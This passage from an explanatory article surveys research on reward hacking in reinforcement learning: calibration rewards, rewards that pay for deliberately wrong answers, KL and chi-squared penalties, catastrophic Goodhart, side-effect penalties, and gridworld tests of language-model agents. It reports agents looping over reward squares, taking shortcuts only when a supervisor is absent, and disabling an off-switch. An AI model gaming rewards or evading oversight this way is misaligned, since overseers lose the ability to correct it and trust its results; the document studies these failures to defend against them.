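The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the policy earns the most on average by stating the true probability. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the policy also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27.

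The RLCR reward is a weighted average of threshold-penalty scores. Suppose an examiner grades one answer at every threshold t, treating it as an abstention wherever t is above the stated confidence q. Averaging the scores with weights of 2(1 − t) gives a right answer 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², as in RLCR. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that other non-negative weights also make honest confidence optimal, without rewarding the policy for being wrong on purpose.

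### Rewards for being wrong on purpose

The balance between correctness and confidence matters because a policy can give an answer it knows is wrong and then predict its own failure perfectly. The table gives the average reward for honest confidence under four schemes.

| Reward | Surely wrong answer | 30% chance of being right | 90% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
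| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0 | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus the logarithm of the probability stated for the actual outcome | 0 | −0.31 | 0.57 |

Under every scheme except RLCR, a policy with a 30% chance of being right would earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of zero. Tan and colleagues report that policies learned to game some rewards of this kind on practical datasets, but only on selected questions. Rewards that met the paper's conditions resisted this gaming.

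RLCR still gives little reward for improving on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the same improvements add 0.11 and 0.27.

### Accuracy and calibration in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. They trained other copies on mathematics. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. A model that always states 100% confidence but is right 63% of the time has an error of 0.37.

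Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Training and test | Original model | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same task | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other tests | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

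RLCR greatly improved calibration on the training tasks with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks it still produced much better calibration than ordinary training, but calibration errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are too large for a user to take the stated confidence literally. The policy also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be right.

RLCR policies also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence, but the reward improves calibration more than the analysis does. Asking the ordinarily trained HotpotQA policy for such an analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR policy had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

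### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a reliable check of correctness. Otherwise the policy learns to state the probability that the checker will accept its answer. If a checker rejects a fifth of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a policy that is right 90% of the time earns the most reward by stating 72% confidence. An AI judge that accepts persuasive errors would reward high confidence in them. Damani and colleagues found that noise in checking mathematics could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers.

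An unreliable answer checker can teach a policy to abstain far too often. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule-based program, and the policy then abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. They say the language model was better at recognising partly correct answers. If a program rejects half of all right answers, a policy that is right 80% of the time is marked right only 40% of the time, and a penalty of 1 for wrong answers then teaches it to abstain.

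The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy. Che and colleagues' collapsed runs show that this can fail when the policy can abstain. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with mandatory answers and a confidence score, giving correctness a weight of 2. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. A single run with the larger model ended with 94% accuracy.

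The confidence in these runs came from a probe rather than the model's written output, so the result doesn't show that training would make written confidence equally reliable. Che and colleagues cite evidence that written confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

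## Penalties for departing from a baseline

Penalties for cheating or wrong answers work only if someone can recognise the fault. Another kind of penalty charges for any large departure from a baseline that the designers already trust:

r′ = r − β × (distance from the baseline).

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to a reference model by penalizing departures from it. An older line of research uses the same kind of penalty to stop agents from disrupting their surroundings. The baseline and the measure of distance determine which departures are heavily penalized. A poor choice of either can leave gaming lightly penalized or give the agent a new incentive to do harm.

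### How a KL penalty treats a wrong score

If training found the best possible policy under a KL penalty, the probabilities of any two answers A and B would satisfy

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this formula to explain gaming. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one 0.1 higher. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy gives the worse answer about 12 times as often as the better one. With β = 0.4, the ratio is only about 1.3.

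*ODIN* (2024) reports on chatbots that gamed their reward by writing long answers. A heavier KL penalty limited the length, but it also kept the chatbots closer to their starting point and lowered their win score.

### High scores at a small KL cost

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a small KL divergence guarantees that a policy is still useful. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error in its score.

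Suppose the reference model gives a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model greatly overrates it. A new policy copies the reference model 99% of the time and gives the useless answer the other 1%. If q is the answer's original probability and α is the share moved onto it, the KL divergence is very nearly

α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log(1 − α).

With α = 0.01 and q = 0.000001, the KL divergence is 0.092 − 0.010, or about 0.082 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). The formula does not include the answer's score. If the reward model overrates the answer by 100 points, the average proxy reward rises by about 1 point, and overrating it by 10,000 points raises the average by about 100 with the same KL divergence. In either case the policy is slightly less useful than the reference model.

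This trick keeps working at higher scores only if very high scores are not too rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In the table, a policy scores above t in a fraction 1/t of its answers, which raises its average reward by about 1 point or more. The last three columns give the KL divergence in nats for three distributions of scores under the reference model.

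| Score t | Share of answers above t in the new policy | Chance falls as 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Chance falls as e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | Normal distribution (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the KL penalty approaches zero as the policy concentrates on rarer and higher scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some policy has a proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. If errors in the proxy cause the heavy tail and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the reference model, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

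If baseline scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by one point requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats. Shifting the whole distribution up by one point achieves this minimum, while relying on rare extreme scores requires much more divergence. The shift favours both answers that are somewhat better and answers that are somewhat overrated. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

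### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The counselling run used 100,000 rollouts. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in that many rollouts, so training may never reinforce it.

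GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits the damage from one extreme score, in the same way that it cancels the size of a penalty for a rare cheat. More generally, a reward with an upper limit rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a limit can create a new problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

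They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They looked at two, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha, and scored two kinds of text:

- On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the small model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous.
- On 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, which is a more realistic reference model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal.

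Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would cost 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. (The paper prints 0.026, but its own scores give 0.019.)

These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not a problem for these two models, although no search can cover all of the possible sequences, which number more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell under optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and true value are not independent.

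In one of their examples, true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the highest scores go to mediocre answers, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from high true value. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average true value back to zero.

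### Staying where the proxy was tested

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) looks for a penalty that does guarantee something about the true reward. Under its definition, a policy is reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a reference policy, called the base policy. The base policy represents the familiar behaviour that the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. The proxy and the true reward must have a positive correlation, r, across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.

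In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed parks its cars on a highway on-ramp, so highway traffic moves freely while everyone on the ramp waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving gave no evidence about how it would affect commutes.

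Let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between what the two policies do. If μ(s, a) is the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less, then

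χ² = E[μ_new(s, a)/μ_base(s, a) − 1],

averaged over the new policy's behaviour.

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. In standard units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. At a given χ², a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond √(1 − r²) · √χ² must therefore come from the true reward.

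For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the bound guarantees that the true reward has improved by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the policy might be worse than the base policy.

The resulting penalty is λ√χ². The theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

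### Why chi-squared, and why visited states

Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example, moving 1% of probability onto a one-in-a-million answer produces a KL divergence of 0.082 nats but a χ² of 100. For the heavy tail in the table, χ² is about 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three rows, while the KL divergence shrinks. If the proxy's variance under the base policy is finite, its average gain can't exceed √χ² standard deviations, so a policy can't combine a huge proxy reward with a tiny chi-squared divergence.

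Laidlaw and colleagues also measure distance by the situations a policy reaches, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the policies' choices in each situation. In their glucose simulation, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step makes nearly the same choices, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee anything about the true reward.

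The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the reply doesn't affect the policy's later inputs. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The share of time the policy spends in each situation is hard to calculate directly, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They used this network's output to estimate the divergence.

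They tested the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
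| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy in every case. The usual KL penalty prevented this collapse, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations it did not really improve on the base policy. The chi-squared penalty recovered most of the possible gain for glucose, but only a small part of it for the pandemic. For the chatbot, it was only slightly better than the KL penalty. The "true" reward for the chatbot was a larger reward model, which turned out to be open to gaming itself.

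The figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case. Developers usually can't measure the true reward well enough to find this strength or to know r. However, the chi-squared and visited-state penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on choices did.

### Penalising drift only on the prompt

Training may not produce the policy that is best under a penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, as some developers do. In theory, doing this over k stages with a KL penalty of β leads to the same best policy as a single stage with a penalty of β/k. In the experiments, the two approaches reached similar proxy rewards, but replacing the reference model gave a significantly higher true reward.

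*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes prompt KL regularisation, a penalty from 2026 that seems to work by changing what the policy learns during training. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token at every position, including those in the prompt. The method penalises differences between the policy's predictions and the reference model's on the prompt only, so the policy's answers can move as far from the reference model as the reward pushes them.

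On three tasks that allowed gaming, this penalty kept the gaming rate below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Accuracy was at least as good as under ordinary training, and the method needed no change to the reward or the environment.

Two further experiments suggest that gaming depends on how the policy represents the task as it reads the prompt. Adjusting the model's activations on the prompt gave a better combination of low gaming and high accuracy than adjusting them on the response. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer gaming from one to another, or reduce it.

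Prompt KL regularisation does not protect against the policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, because it does not penalise moving probability onto an overrated answer. Its success suggests that, on these tasks, gaming begins with a change in how the policy processes the problem. A policy that learned to exploit its reward without such a change could avoid the penalty.

### Penalties for side effects

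Before language models became the main concern, researchers used baselines to stop agents from causing damage that the reward didn't cover. A robot told to carry a box across a room might break a vase on the way. Listing everything it must not break is impractical, so researchers tried to penalise unnecessary change in general.

Researchers tested these penalties in gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time on a small grid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided a standard set, each with a reward function for the agent and a separate performance function that measures safety. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it.

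*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates a side-effect penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. One obvious measure, whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, fails in the box gridworld because whichever route the agent takes, it ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both routes get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

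Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many options the agent has lost. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the agent is already in state s and 0 if it can't get from x to s. In between, R falls by a constant factor for each step that the journey takes. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it costs more than pushing it to the side.

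Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could still collect under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward for its actual task becomes

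r(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

For example, suppose there are three extra goals, and after doing nothing the agent could score 10, 8 and 6 on them. If pushing the box into a corner changes these to 10, 2 and 0, the total change is 12 out of 24. With λ = 0.67, the researchers' default, the penalty is about 0.33. If pushing the box aside only lowers the 8 to 7, the penalty is about 0.03.

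The extra goals don't need to be about boxes. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box gridworld. They argue that this works because the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve many others.

The penalty also applies when an action makes the agent better able to achieve the extra goals. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on only increases what it can achieve. In the experiments, an agent penalised only for losses did disable its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful change.

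### When the baseline rewards harm

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds with conveyor belts to show the effects of a badly chosen baseline. In the first, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it, while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as an irreversible change even though the agent didn't cause it. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties therefore took the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty caused the harmful behaviour.

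Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another problem in the second gridworld, where the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step until the agent puts it back on the belt to break.

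Suppose each deviation loses the agent 2 points per step, and 15 steps remain after the rescue. An agent that puts the vase back does so after two steps. The third column compares each step with a world in which the agent never acted, and the last column with one in which it skipped only its latest action.

| Behaviour | Reward | Total, compared with never acting | Total, compared with skipping the latest action |
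|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | 50 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Rescue the vase, then put it back | 50 | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

The stepwise baseline in the last column penalizes the rescue only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. But a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact one step later, so the method needs a refinement that compares forecasts of what will happen next, with and without the latest action.

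Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in similar gridworlds. When the baseline was the starting state, their agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person. When the baseline was never acting, the agent rescued a vase from the belt and then put it back. The agent with a stepwise baseline and forecasts passed all five tests.

The stepwise baseline still relies on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where it would crash if it did nothing for a moment. Since the crash would ruin everything in the car anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Relative reachability also compares every pair of states, which is possible only in environments not much larger than a gridworld.

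*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the estimates of future reward with other scoring functions. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee covers only outcomes that someone has defined as undesirable.

### Language models in the gridworlds

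Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the 2017 gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not state the goal. They recorded both the observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want, in each task where the two could conflict.

In the box gridworld, four large models scored 32 to 42 on the observed reward and 6 to 10 points less on the hidden one. The researchers did not train any models on this task or try a side-effect penalty. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns the same problem into a database migration, in which an agent can irreversibly replace the database's structure.

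Models sometimes earned a high hidden reward by behaving safely by accident. In a task about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the square that could shut it down for an object to collect and walked straight onto it.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen2.5 models on four of the tasks. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow squares in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can see whether a supervisor is present. Taking a short cut carries a penalty only when the supervisor is there, but the hidden reward applies the penalty either way.

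| Task and model size | Before training, observed and hidden | After training, observed and hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24, −23 | about 22, near 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35, −29 | about 22, near 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | −50, −56 | about 25, about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63, −63 | about 40, about 25 |

In Boat Race, the policies stepped back and forth over one arrow square. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of roughly 50, but the policies never tried it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial ability to read the grid, which let them find the nearest reward at once, so GRPO reinforced that success before they had explored anything else.

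Training raised the hidden reward in every row because the untrained models were so poor. If the untrained model is the base policy, these results would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. However, the proxy reward moved much further than the true objective.

Leaving the goal out of the prompt might also explain some of the failures. When the researchers told the untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without that instruction.

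An ordinary penalty can reinforce the wrong behavior even in a task with no hidden reward. In Island Navigation, the agent loses a point for each step, and walking into the water ends the attempt. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Ending an attempt quickly in the water lost fewer points than wandering for 50 steps, so GRPO reinforced walking into the water. One run with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but others did not.

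Several remedies failed to stop the gaming:

- Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts led to the same behaviour.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the short cut in Absent Supervisor.
- Showing the policy its last 10 steps instead of its last 2 did not help it notice that it was repeating itself.
- A small bonus for random word choices had no effect on the gaming, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

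All the runs already included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which the researchers did not vary. A stronger penalty might have reduced the gaming, but it would also have made it harder to learn to complete a lap, because it would have kept the new policy closer to the reference model. That model was the untrained policy, which scored close to the minimum on every task.
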